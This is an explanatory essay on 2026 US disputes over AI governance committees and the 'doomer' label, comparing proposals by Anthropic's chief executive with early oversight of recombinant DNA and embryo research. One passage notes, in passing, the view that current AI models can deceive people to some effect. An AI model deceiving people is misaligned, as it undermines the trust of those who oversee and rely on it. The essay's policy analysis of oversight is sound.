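# Steering AI through committees: the proposals, the "doomer" label and the evidence from earlier technologies

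## What the dispute is about: the bodies, their powers and the labels

AI governance committees are standing groups with a say over how companies develop artificial intelligence. Some only give advice, while others can block the release of a product. Researchers, executives and legislators have proposed many such bodies since 2015, and in 2026 the proposals became the subject of a national political dispute in the United States. Supporters want the committees because they think AI could do great harm, and some of them think it could kill everyone. Opponents call these people "doomers" and suspect them of trying to sell products or shut out competitors.

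Most of the dispute appears in one exchange from September 2026. On 12 September Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which asked his own industry to slow down. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside every company that builds frontier models (the most capable current models), that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, and that governments then seek some coordination with authoritarian states. He wrote that Anthropic's earlier support for regulation had already got it "accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture".

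The US vice president, JD Vance, responded within two days. He told reporters that there were "obviously risks to AI" but that companies begging for regulation looked to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse", IANS reported in *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation*. Soon afterwards, however, he said on the All-In podcast that everybody he knew had told him Amodei was "very earnest" and was not after regulatory capture, according to NDTV's *Don't Build Frankenstein And Then Ask For Regulation*. He still rejected the proposal, saying that companies that believed they were building Frankenstein should stop and give other firms the tools to defend themselves.

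### Three questions in one quarrel

Vance softened his view of Amodei's motives but didn't change his position on the policy, which suggests that his position never depended on those motives. The dispute involves three separate questions: whether the warnings are sincere, whether they are true, and whether the proposed body would do any good.

People combine their answers in almost every way. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won't* argues that AI will probably not end civilisation but will do real damage, that the executives have some legitimate concern and also a financial interest, and that there is little hope of regulation making AI safer, which the writer considers a problem. The media scholar Dave Karpf thinks Amodei believes what he says but argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Amodei's evaluators would fail. According to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*,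 Thomas Claburn of The Register finds the extinction warnings unpersuasive but wants laws that would jail executives whose models do harm.

Someone's motive for making a claim cannot settle whether it is true. Suppose a heating engineer says that a boiler leaks carbon monoxide, and he will earn money from the repair. Beforehand, the householder thought there was a 10% chance of a leak. If the engineer reports a leak in every house he visits, his report carries no information, so the chance stays at 10% rather than falling to zero. If he reports every real leak but also invents one in a quarter of sound boilers, the chance rises to about 31%. A dishonest motive weakens his testimony but does not affect whether the boiler leaks, which the householder can check with a meter.

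Nobody can measure the danger of AI systems that do not exist yet, however sincere their warnings are. A Washington Post editorial quoted in The Week makes this point against the insiders, arguing that the people closest to AI have no "special knowledge" of what future machines will become. So evidence about what a speaker gains or gives up by issuing a warning bears on the marketing charge, which is the claim that people warn about AI danger to sell AI products or protect the companies that make them, or that the warnings have this effect whatever the intention. It bears much less on whether AI is dangerous. Similarly, Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, treats the vice president's half-sceptical stance as an act and a model for Republican politicians, but even if that is right, Vance could still be correct about the proposal.

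### What each kind of body can do

The third question has no general answer because the word "committee" covers bodies with very different powers. The most useful question about any such body is whether a developer can ignore it and keep working.

| Kind of body | What it can do | Where its power ends | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Study a problem and recommend action | Nobody has to follow the advice | The National AI Advisory Committee, which Congress created in 2020 to advise the president |
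| Company board or ethics council | Hold back the company's own product, if the company has granted that power | It cannot bind a rival firm | OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which gained the power to delay a launch in 2024 |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Write rules for an industry that funds it, and punish members who break them | A government agency supervises it | FINRA, which polices US stockbrokers under the Securities and Exchange Commission |
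| Licensing agency | Forbid an activity until it grants permission | Its authority stops at the border | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose licence every US civilian power reactor needs |

Several proposals from 2026 fall between these rows. Amodei wants outside assessors with employee-like access, called embedded evaluators, to check whether a company follows its own safety commitments, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as the finished model. These powers don't include stopping a release, so the evaluators would resemble an advisory panel with unusually good information. SE Gyges, a critic whom Karpf quotes, says that Anthropic could revoke any authority over it held by METR, the evaluation group that Amodei names as a candidate.

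The Trump administration chose pre-release review, in which an outside body tests a model before the public gets it. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that developers voluntarily let US intelligence agencies screen frontier models under this arrangement. Amodei had asked for something firmer in an earlier policy paper, where he argued that the government should have authority to intervene in the deployment of systems that present significant risks, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That authority need not amount to licensing, which requires a company to get approval before it releases a model. If officials can only intervene, the company may release the model until they object, so slow or undecided officials hold up a release only under licensing.

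A self-regulatory organisation for AI also has backers, including Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, opposes the idea, and his objections appear in Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026).

### Too strong and too weak

Critics attack these bodies from two directions. Some find them obstructive and say they delay useful products, fall under the control of the biggest companies and let China take the lead. *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant*, from The Dossier, a newsletter fiercely hostile to the AI safety movement, makes all of these arguments. It calls Amodei's plan a bid for "an AI cartel", predicts compliance costs that smaller competitors could not afford, and expects the international step to end in "a U.N. for AI" and a disarmament deal with Beijing. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's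 chief AI scientist, criticizes them more calmly. He told TVW that "capture and centralized control of AI is the biggest danger", because people will get most of their information through AI.

The Chinese newspaper Global Times also objected, but for the opposite reason. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the newspaper described Amodei's plan as an attempt to preserve an American monopoly and keep China out of AI governance. The same plan seems unlikely to both surrender the lead to China and lock China out. The outcome would depend on terms that nobody had yet negotiated, such as whether limits on chip exports stayed in place.

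Other critics think the bodies are weak. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a mechanism to monitor and enforce an optional slowdown, and *AI and Its Discontents*, published in Dispatches, compared it to "a plaintive wail from the committee-room" as the dinosaur-killing asteroid comes down. The essay also objects that SB 53, California's AI transparency law, lets developers write their own safety standards and amend them when they need to. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even the example Anthropic sets for its rivals "woefully inadequate". Amodei himself worries that political institutions are slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* he likens them to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who needs a whole day to greet another tree.

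Some of these complaints are compatible. A reporting rule that costs every company the same few million dollars could ruin a start-up, barely affect Anthropic and prevent no catastrophe, so a body can burden small firms too much while doing too little to restrain large ones. But critics cannot consistently claim that the same committee is too weak to delay any company and that it would slow companies enough to lose the race with China.

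Supporters defend the committees on grounds of foresight, legitimacy and predictability. The foresight argument is that safety research needs time. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. The legitimacy argument is that people outside the companies should have a say in a technology that will change their lives, and that public deliberation also takes time. The predictability argument is that a company can be more careful if it knows that its competitors face the same standard, and can plan if the standard does not change with each election. Vance also wants stability, and told reporters that Congress and the White House should agree on any rules so that they would "stick", according to IANS.

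### Four ideas from older disputes

Few of these arguments began with AI. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can change a technology cheaply when it is new, but they don't yet know what it will do. By the time they know, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. Collingridge mainly recommended making decisions that people could reverse once they had learned more, rather than trying to forecast better.

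Amodei's explanation of why he thought little of the 2023 calls for a pause illustrates the early half of the dilemma. He says the models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to much effect, so studying their risks would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks current models can teach researchers about the risks while the industry can still slow down. Critics can dispute this without judging his character, by arguing either that studying today's models still reveals little about the dangerous ones or that competition has already gone too far for anyone to slow it.

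George Stigler's "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971) is the classic account of regulatory capture, in which a regulated industry gets its regulator to serve the industry's interests. Stigler argued that industries often seek regulation because a government can do things for them that they cannot do themselves, above all keep out new competitors. A few firms share the gains and so have a strong reason to lobby, while the costs are spread over millions of customers who each lose too little to organise. One of his tests used the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. The limits tended to be stricter where railways carried freight over short distances, because trucks threatened them most there.

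Writers in the AI dispute use capture theory to support opposite conclusions. The Dossier's writer uses it to argue against having the body at all, while Karpf uses it to argue for state enforcement. Karpf asks who would pay the embedded evaluators. If they earn a fifth of what the engineers at the next desk earn, they will sooner or later apply for the engineers' jobs, and if they earn the same, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as his precedent, are in the banks because the government requires it. Karpf's argument is strong against a purely voluntary scheme but weaker as a case for government, since the truck limits were government rules.

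Bruce Yandle's "Bootleggers and Baptists" (1983) explains how sincere and self-interested people end up on the same side. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays for moral reasons. Bootleggers liked the same laws because they shut down legal competitors for a day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, and the bootleggers had the money. The theory assumes the Baptists were sincere, so it is more careful than the charge that everyone who warns about AI is selling something. It also leaves open whether Sunday closing was good for the town. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic of its safety practices, denies that safety advocates raise the alarm to help AI companies, but he sees "a real risk" that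 many of them are too cozy with those companies to propose anything that would hurt.

The last idea is the burden of proof. Under a precautionary approach, the developer of a risky technology must show that it is safe enough before using it. Adam Thierer's *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) defended the opposite default: people should be free to experiment, and society should deal with most problems as they appear. A licensing agency puts precaution into law, while a court that awards damages after an accident fits Thierer's approach. But Thierer makes an exception when there is a compelling argument that an invention will cause serious harm. A compelling argument that AI will cause extinction would qualify, so the dispute about defaults becomes a dispute about whether the warnings are true.

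### Where "doomer" comes from

By 2008, "doomer" was in use on internet forums whose members expected oil shortages and social collapse. In 2018, users of the message board 4chan drew the Doomer as a cartoon of a gloomy man in his twenties who had given up, and from 2019 the word spread to people who thought climate catastrophe was unavoidable. AI researchers and their online circles had a related expression, "p(doom)", for the probability that AI ends in catastrophe. It goes back at least to a 2009 comment on the forum LessWrong and became widely known in 2023.

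"Doomer" is a mostly hostile label for people who warn that AI could cause human extinction or something comparable. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that super PACs (campaign funds that may spend without limit) backed by Meta, OpenAI and technology figures close to Trump use the label. Sacks blames a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. After someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". OpenAI is hard to place in this dispute, though, because Altman endorsed Amodei's call to slow down in September.

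People called "doomers" mostly say that they work in "AI safety". A few like the word, such as the campaigner Liron Shapira, who introduces his show as Doom Debates in *Talking AI Doom with Dr. Claire Berlinski & Friends*. The older sense of "doomer" implies resignation, which doesn't fit them well. According to GZERO Media, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend), puts the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at around 10%. He therefore thinks survival over that period is much more likely than not.

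They also disagree on policy. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports on a picnic about slowing AI down, in a park between the offices of Anthropic and OpenAI. One guest, Skye Gunasekaran, saw safety as an engineering problem and favoured international cooperation to slow the race. Elliot Callender, who had spent more than a month protesting outside OpenAI, wanted to stop advanced AI development completely. Matthew Khoriaty wanted heavy regulation, and would treat AI companies like people "managing dangerous animals".

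By November 2026 the "doomer" label covered both Anthropic and critics who openly opposed it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) Amodei called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Later that month Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and others signed a "MisAnthropic Statement", which accused Anthropic of exploiting its reputation for safety to further its commercial and political ambitions. The Dossier's *AI Doomers Agree on One Thing* calls both Anthropic and the signatories "doomers", arguing that both would hand control of AI to a central authority. The newsletter's earlier *AI Doomers Don't Want to Stop AI. They Want to Control It* conceded that most of the people it attacks are "genuinely sincere".

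## 1973 to 1990: committees set up early for gene splicing and embryo research

People who want AI committees often cite gene splicing as the precedent because the scientists who developed it asked for rules before it had hurt anyone. Half a century later, we can check what that early steering achieved and what its drawbacks were. Embryo research is a useful comparison because Britain and the United States received very similar ethical advice about it within five years of each other, then handled the research through very different institutions.

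### The halt and the conference

Recombinant DNA is DNA assembled from more than one source, usually different species. To make it, a researcher uses an enzyme to cut open a plasmid, a small loop of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their chromosome. The researcher then lets a fragment of foreign DNA join the loop and puts it back into a bacterium. Each time the bacterium divides, it copies the foreign gene too. Talbot, in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research*, pointed out that the new DNA usually makes up less than a thousandth of the cell's total, so nobody was making creatures that were half frog and half bacterium. But a single gene can be enough to make a bacterium produce a toxin or resist an antibiotic, and the usual host was *E. coli*, a species that lives in the human gut.

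Researchers themselves first raised concerns about gene splicing. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was splicing DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals. A colleague, Robert Pollack, warned him that such molecules might endanger laboratory workers if they got into *E. coli*. Berg had not planned to put them into bacteria, but he held off because he could not be certain his staff were safe, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. In the summer of 1973, other scientists moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Participants at a conference that June voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

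In July 1974 his committee published its answer, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), which asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including tumour viruses, to DNA that copies itself. The committee asked only for careful thought about experiments with other animal DNA. It also called for an international meeting early the next year and for an advisory committee set up by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of the research. It conceded that its concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The eleven signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, whose own experiments had helped prompt the concern, and James Watson, the co-discoverer of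 DNA's structure. Nobody could enforce the halt, but according to the National Library of Medicine, every laboratory observed it.

About 150 people from 15 countries met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975 to decide whether to end a pause on some gene-splicing experiments. They agreed that most experiments should go ahead if the safeguards matched the estimated risk. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) described four levels of precaution. At the lowest, researchers would wear laboratory coats and not eat at the bench. At the highest, they would work behind air locks, shower on the way out and filter or burn the exhaust air. The conference also favoured using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. It kept a few experiments off limits, such as cloning toxin genes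 or growing more than 10 litres of a culture that made something harmful.

The scientists expected some of their judgments to be wrong. They wrote that protection should be greatest at the beginning and change as knowledge improved, and that many of the hazards might prove smaller than they suspected. This was a sensible response to the Collingridge dilemma, which Collingridge described five years later, but it depended on somebody having the power to change the rules.

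### How the rules worked, and how they got stuck

NIH had created its Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) in October 1974, and the committee first met the day after Asilomar ended. Its 14 members were all scientists. RAC could only make recommendations, and the NIH director made the final decision. The committee finished its proposal in December 1975 after three drafts, a process that the director, Donald Fredrickson, later described in *A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States* as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure". Fredrickson then held a public hearing, which many of the scientists resented, and issued the guidelines on 23 June 1976. NIH acknowledged in *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research* that they were stricter than what Asilomar had recommended.

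Each experiment had to meet requirements for both the laboratory and the organism, and a safer organism could make up for a simpler laboratory. A P1 laboratory resembled an ordinary hospital microbiology lab, P2 added safety cabinets for some operations, P3 kept the whole room at low pressure so that air flowed inwards, and in P4 scientists worked through gloves fixed into airtight cabinets. For the organism, EK1 meant the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12, which rarely settles in the human bowel. EK2 meant a strain altered so that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. For EK3, researchers also had to test that claim by feeding the bacteria to animals.

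These guidelines were not law, so NIH could withdraw a scientist's funding but could not fine anyone or close a laboratory. In 1980 an American investigator carried out gene transfer experiments on people in Italy and Israel, and NIH later cut off his funding for misleading regulators, according to the Institute of Medicine's *Historical and Policy Timelines for Recombinant DNA Technology* (2014). Other federal agencies adopted the same guidelines for the research they funded.

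Companies that took no federal money were free to ignore the NIH guidelines. Talbot counts 16 bills on recombinant DNA in Congress in 1977 alone. Some would have extended the rules to industry, but none reached a vote of the full House or Senate. Most companies complied anyway. By 1983, 51 of them had registered safety committees with NIH, and firms had voluntarily asked permission to grow large volumes of bacteria that made human insulin and other proteins. They probably complied partly because they feared a stricter law and wanted to hire scientists who already followed the guidelines. Still, NIH's power came mainly from funding the research, and no agency has that power over AI companies that raise their own money.

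The serious flaw was that NIH had said it would revise the guidelines often but had not set a procedure for doing so. Fredrickson wrote that they clearly needed changing within six months, yet they stayed "practically frozen" for two and a half years. He partly blamed the original membership, because the molecular biologists had not consulted enough experts on infection, who better understood how unlikely K-12 was to start an epidemic. Such experts met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 and agreed that inserting foreign DNA could not turn K-12 into a dangerous germ.

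RAC published a complete rewrite of the rules that September. NIH then held a hearing, called more meetings on viruses and plant diseases, prepared an environmental assessment, published a 136-page proposal, received 170 responses and attended another hearing. The new rules took effect on 2 January 1979. Meanwhile, one group of opponents had sued to stop all recombinant research, and another plaintiff had tried to block an experiment that Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin had designed to measure the risk. The experiment would test whether *E. coli* carrying DNA from a mouse virus could infect mice. The court allowed it, and in 1979 the two scientists and their colleagues reported that the bacteria were far less infectious than the virus itself.

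The 1979 rules included a procedure for amending them. Anyone could propose a change, NIH would publish it at least 30 days before a RAC meeting, RAC would debate it in public and vote, and an official would decide. After that, NIH amended the rules about every three months. Most of the dates below come from Johnson (1982), *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*. The last column shows the time since the June 1973 conference.

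| Date | Event | Time since first concern |
|---|---|---|
| June 1973 | Scientists at a conference vote to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the risk | – |
| July 1974 | Berg's committee asks for a voluntary halt to two types of experiment | 1 year 1 month |
| February 1975 | The Asilomar conference recommends resuming most work under safeguards | 1 year 8 months |
| June 1976 | NIH issues its guidelines, the first rules | 3 years |
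| January 1979 | The first relaxation takes effect: lower containment in general, and exemptions for the safest experiments | 5 years 7 months |
| January 1980 | NIH lowers containment for many K-12 experiments; about 80% of all studies use that strain | 6 years 7 months |
| July 1981 | NIH exempts K-12 research from the guidelines | 8 years 1 month |
| April 1982 | NIH simplifies the guidelines but keeps them mandatory for the institutions it funds | 8 years 10 months |
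| October 1982 | US regulators approve human insulin made in bacteria, the first drug from the technique | 9 years 4 months |

The last relaxation in the table was milder than one proposed in 1981. David Baltimore, who had signed the 1974 letter, and Allan Campbell proposed turning the guidelines into a voluntary code without penalties. RAC, which had drafted the guidelines, instead voted 17 to 3 for a version from Susan Gottesman that relaxed them but kept them compulsory.

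### Cambridge writes its own rules

Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Some of its own biologists objected, and in June 1976 a local weekly put "Biohazards at Harvard" on its cover. Mayor Alfred Vellucci, who enjoyed fighting the university, called a public hearing, which took place on the day NIH issued its guidelines. Two weeks later the city council voted 5–4 for a three-month halt to P3 and P4 experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, and later extended the halt by three months.

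Some of the language resembled today's AI dispute. The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’* recalls a residents' committee writing that a nuclear accident would at least be quick, whereas death from DNA testing might be "lingering and painful". In the national press, Time's *Doomsday* ran with the subtitle "Tinkering with Life".

The council gave the question to seven residents, including a former mayor who sold heating oil, a nurse, a social worker and an engineer. Talbot writes that none of them had known anything about recombinant DNA. They heard 75 hours of testimony and ran their meetings like a jury, according to Cambridge Day. They unanimously recommended allowing the research under the NIH guidelines with a few additions. Dalton reported at the time, in *City Council Approves DNA Research*, that Vellucci tried and failed to amend the resulting ordinance into a complete ban. The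 council then passed the ordinance 9–0 in February 1977, with Vellucci voting in favour.

The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) banned P4 experiments, required EK2 bacteria for all P3 work, and made violations punishable by a fine of $200 a day and closure. It also required scientists in Cambridge to get approval from a new city committee before using a lower level of containment than NIH had set in June 1976, even if NIH had since allowed it. This requirement became more important as NIH relaxed its rules.

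Scientists complained. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) quotes a letter in which Baltimore told the provost of MIT that he wanted to do work that NIH allowed but Cambridge forbade: "We need to be cloning now." Harvard biologists borrowed bench space at MIT and elsewhere until their own laboratory was ready.

Scheffler's main finding is that companies reacted differently. Biogen, a biotechnology firm based in Switzerland, looked for an American site in 1980. One of its investors warned that the local committee would limit it in Cambridge, but an internal document argued that in Cambridge "the battle […] has been fought", while neighbouring towns were uncertain. When the company wrote to the city, it emerged that officials had accidentally repealed the ordinance in 1978. Biogen worked with the city on a new one. It accepted inspections, health monitoring and fees, and refused only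 an annual review of its permit, because it was about to spend millions of dollars on a building it might then be unable to use. The council passed the revised ordinance in April 1981.

Another company, the Genetics Institute, first tried Somerville, a neighbouring city with no rules. Two hundred residents came to a meeting, the aldermen refused a permit, and the company left. It met more opposition in Boston, which also had no rules at the time, and settled in Cambridge in 1982. By 2024, ninety communities in the area had their own regulations, and the area had the world's densest cluster of biotechnology companies.

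This is good evidence for the predictability argument, that a business can operate under strict rules if they don't change, but weaker evidence that the rules attracted anyone. Biogen's scientific advisers wanted to be close to MIT and Harvard, which alone nearly required the company to locate in Cambridge. In California, Genentech chose industrial South San Francisco partly to avoid public demands for regulation, and the industry flourished there too.

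### Was the caution worth it?

Berg came to think that it was. In his view the halt slowed research briefly, and the standard rules that followed helped the work proceed safely and did much to calm the public. Cobb (2025) likewise says in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* that people who take insulin should be grateful for Asilomar. Fredrickson gave a more political defence. By early 1976 the Asilomar agreements were losing their hold on scientists, and critics in several cities were threatening to seek local bans if federal standards did not arrive soon. On this account, without NIH's guidelines every university town would have faced something like Cambridge's halt.

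Watson reached the opposite conclusion and turned against the restrictions within a few years of signing the 1974 letter. In *The DNA Story* (1981), a collection of documents he edited with John Tooze, he treated the affair as a great waste of time and money over a danger for which there was no evidence. Against Fredrickson, he argued that the public might never have become frightened if scientists had not announced a halt. A Somerville alderman also raised the scientists' early alarm, but as a reason for the public's fear to be taken seriously. He asked the Genetics Institute's scientists how they thought the research felt to people in Somerville if it had frightened people with a scientific background five years earlier.

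Both men can point to facts, partly because they are talking about different restrictions. The halt covered two types of experiment for seven months, while the frozen guidelines covered the whole field for thirty months, and for most of that time NIH knew they needed revision. Watson's complaint is therefore much stronger against the lack of an amendment procedure than against the letter he signed. His complaint is not only hindsight, since experts on infection could have told RAC in 1975 much of what they said at Falmouth in 1977.

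The race to make insulin shows that the rules hindered some research more than others. Walter Gilbert of Harvard feared delay under the Cambridge ordinance and took his cloning experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory. Stephen Hall's *Invisible Frontiers* (1987) recounts how his team later discovered that, because of contamination, they had cloned a rat's insulin gene instead of a human one. Genentech's scientists built the human gene from chemicals, which freed them from the strict containment that NIH required for DNA taken from human cells. They had bacteria making human insulin in 1978, while the original guidelines were still in force. Most of the four years from then until approval were spent on scaling up production and on clinical trials. The rules therefore probably did little to delay the first product, and did more harm to basic research on viruses,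 where containment was strictest.

Nobody has traced an epidemic to recombinant DNA, but this does not prove that the precautions worked, because the danger may never have existed. A fair judgment depends on what a careful person could have known in 1974, and on that basis a short pause on two types of experiment is easy to defend.

Sheila Jasanoff, Benjamin Hurlbut and Krishanu Saha argued in *CRISPR Democracy* (2015) that the scientists at Asilomar narrowed the discussion to accidental release, which they were qualified to discuss, and so kept the public out of decisions about what genetic engineering was for. Hurlbut added in "Remembering the Future" (2015) that later scientists learned from Asilomar to claim the right to decide which possible futures deserve attention, leaving the law to catch up. The molecular biologist Robert Sinsheimer had already written in 1975 that the conference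 gave no explicit consideration to the broader social or ethical implications (quoted in Inf'OGM, 2025).

Weapons were the most dangerous omission. Three respected scientists whom the Soviet Union sent to Asilomar hid their connection to its biological weapons programme, according to South Seattle Emerald's *Scientists Came Together to Set Biosafety Standards at Asilomar* (2025). In June 1982 RAC declined to add a ban on developing biological weapons to the guidelines, because it considered the international convention of 1972 broad enough. The Soviet Union had signed that convention, which did not stop its programme, but an American laboratory code could not have stopped it either. The Soviet programme is therefore a better argument for inspections under the treaty than for a broader RAC.

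The criticism about the public is harder to assess. Cambridge put ordinary residents in charge, and they came to almost the same conclusion as the experts. They also left out the ethics, and their report called the "philosophical issues" raised by genetic engineering "beyond the scope of our charge". That may have been because the council had asked them only about public health. If so, Jasanoff and Hurlbut would say the question had been settled before the residents began.

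In February 2025, about fifty years after the original conference, a broader group met at Asilomar to discuss biological weapons, artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and the release of engineered organisms outside laboratories. Participants published 27 separate appeals, called "entreaties", as Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* describes, but no joint set of rules. An entreaty needed only 30 participants to sign it, according to Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*. One subject was mirror life, hypothetical organisms made of molecules that are mirror images of natural ones. The organisers answered the old complaint that the conference was too narrow by admitting far more subjects, but they gave up the agreement that had let NIH turn the 1975 statement into rules. Civil society groups still challenged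 the meeting's democratic legitimacy in an open statement, and GMWatch's *Civil society groups warn new Asilomar conference* (2025) summed up their message as saying that scientists must not regulate themselves.

### Embryo research in two countries

Louise Brown, the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), was born in England in July 1978. Doctors who fertilise eggs in a dish can also study the embryos, and many people objected to that because they believed an embryo is already a human being. Unlike the fear of escaped bacteria, this objection would not fade as evidence came in.

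Since 1975, federal rules in the United States had required an Ethics Advisory Board to review any proposal for IVF research before the government could fund it, but the health department did not convene the board until 1978. In May 1979 the board reported that such research was ethically acceptable under certain conditions. One condition was that scientists should not keep an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation.

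The department never acted on the report, and in 1980 it let the board's charter and funding run out. But it kept the rule requiring the board's approval for federal funding of IVF research, so scientists could not get that funding until Congress removed the rule in 1993. Pierre Soupart of Vanderbilt University, whose application had been the test case, died in 1981 without receiving his grant. In 1996 Congress banned federal funding for research that destroys embryos, and it has renewed the ban every year since.

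Britain started later, in July 1982, when the government appointed a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock whose members included doctors, scientists, lawyers, a theologian and social workers. It reported in 1984 and then dissolved. A majority recommended allowing research on embryos up to 14 days old, making it a crime to go further, and creating a statutory authority to license each project. Anne McLaren, the committee's embryologist, had explained that at about 15 days a line called the primitive streak appears, which marks where the body will form. Until about then an embryo can still split into twins, so it is not yet clearly one individual. Warnock also wanted a limit that anybody could check, and it is easier to count days than to agree on when moral status begins. Three members opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos for research.

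In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell that would have banned embryo research. The bill failed only because its supporters ran out of parliamentary time. The Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists then set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority, which inspected clinics and approved projects for five years without any legal power. Scientists and patients used those years to campaign. In April 1990 a London team announced the first pregnancies from embryos it had tested for inherited disease. Days later the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research, and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act created the licensing authority that Warnock had proposed.

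The authority opened in 1991, allowing British scientists to do publicly funded embryo research under licence. Parliament added stem cell research to the permitted purposes in 2001, and in 2016 the authority licensed a London laboratory to edit genes in embryos. In the United States, the lapse of the board cut off both public funding and public oversight, but scientists kept developing the technology. They relied on private money and worked with few federal controls. In 1998 James Thomson of the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, with funding from the company Geron.

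It is unclear how much of this difference the institutions caused. Both committees gave nearly the same advice, down to the number of days, so bad advice can't explain what happened in the United States. But abortion was a far more powerful issue in American elections after 1973, and administrations that opposed it had little desire to revive the board. The lapsed charter let them block research without having to defend a ban. In Britain the government controlled the parliamentary timetable and had promised MPs a free vote.

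The British bill shows most clearly that creating a licensing authority does not guarantee that research will be allowed. It gave MPs two alternative clauses, one allowing embryo research and one forbidding it, and the same authority would have regulated fertility clinics in either case. Germany also passed an embryo protection law in 1990, which made research on embryos a crime. The British institutions probably kept the question open. The voluntary authority supervised research for five years, which MPs could then judge. The Act then gave scientists a settlement that a change of minister could not undo.

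### The features that mattered

The four bodies with a standing role differed in who could change the rules, who made the decisions, what legal force they had and when they would end.

| Body | Who could loosen the rules | Who sat on it | Legal footing | End date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAC (US, 1974) | The NIH director, with no set procedure until 1979 | Scientists only at first; at least 6 of 25 from law, ethics, public health and similar fields after 1978 | A condition of federal grants | None |
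| Cambridge Biohazards Committee (1977) | The committee for each relaxation by NIH; the city council for the ban on P4 | City health officials and at least three appointees | City ordinance, with fines | None |
| Ethics Advisory Board (US, 1978) | The health secretary | Doctors, lawyers, ethicists and others | Federal regulation | The charter lapsed in 1980, but the need for approval did not |
| Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (UK, 1990) | The authority for licence conditions; Parliament for the 14 days | A majority from outside medicine and embryo research | Act of Parliament, with criminal penalties | None |

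RAC provides the clearest test of the power to loosen rules, because its record before and after 1979 can be compared. The rules went thirty months without a revision before 1979, and afterwards NIH revised them about every three months. The new procedure doesn't explain all of this change, since the evidence of safety had improved and the politics had cooled. But the experts at Falmouth had supplied the main evidence a year and a half before the rules changed. Britain chose to make loosening difficult by putting the 14-day limit on embryo research in the Act, so the licensing authority cannot extend it even for a single promising project. A limit this hard to change suits a moral boundary, which people want to be able to rely on, much better than it suits an uncertain judgement about the risks of bacteria.

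Expert control helped RAC less than its members had expected, because they lacked some of the expertise the job required. Fredrickson at first doubted that lay members could follow the science. He changed his mind when he saw that a broader committee under a former congressman, Ray Thornton, eased the political tension, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981*. Lay members did not stop progress either, since NIH relaxed the rules faster after they joined.

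Putting decisions into law made them last, which protected embryo research in Britain and suppressed it in Germany. Fredrickson was glad that Congress never passed a recombinant DNA law, since a statute based on the fears of 1977 would have been harder to amend than the guidelines, which took him two years to revise. Without a federal law, however, private companies could still choose whether to comply at the national level.

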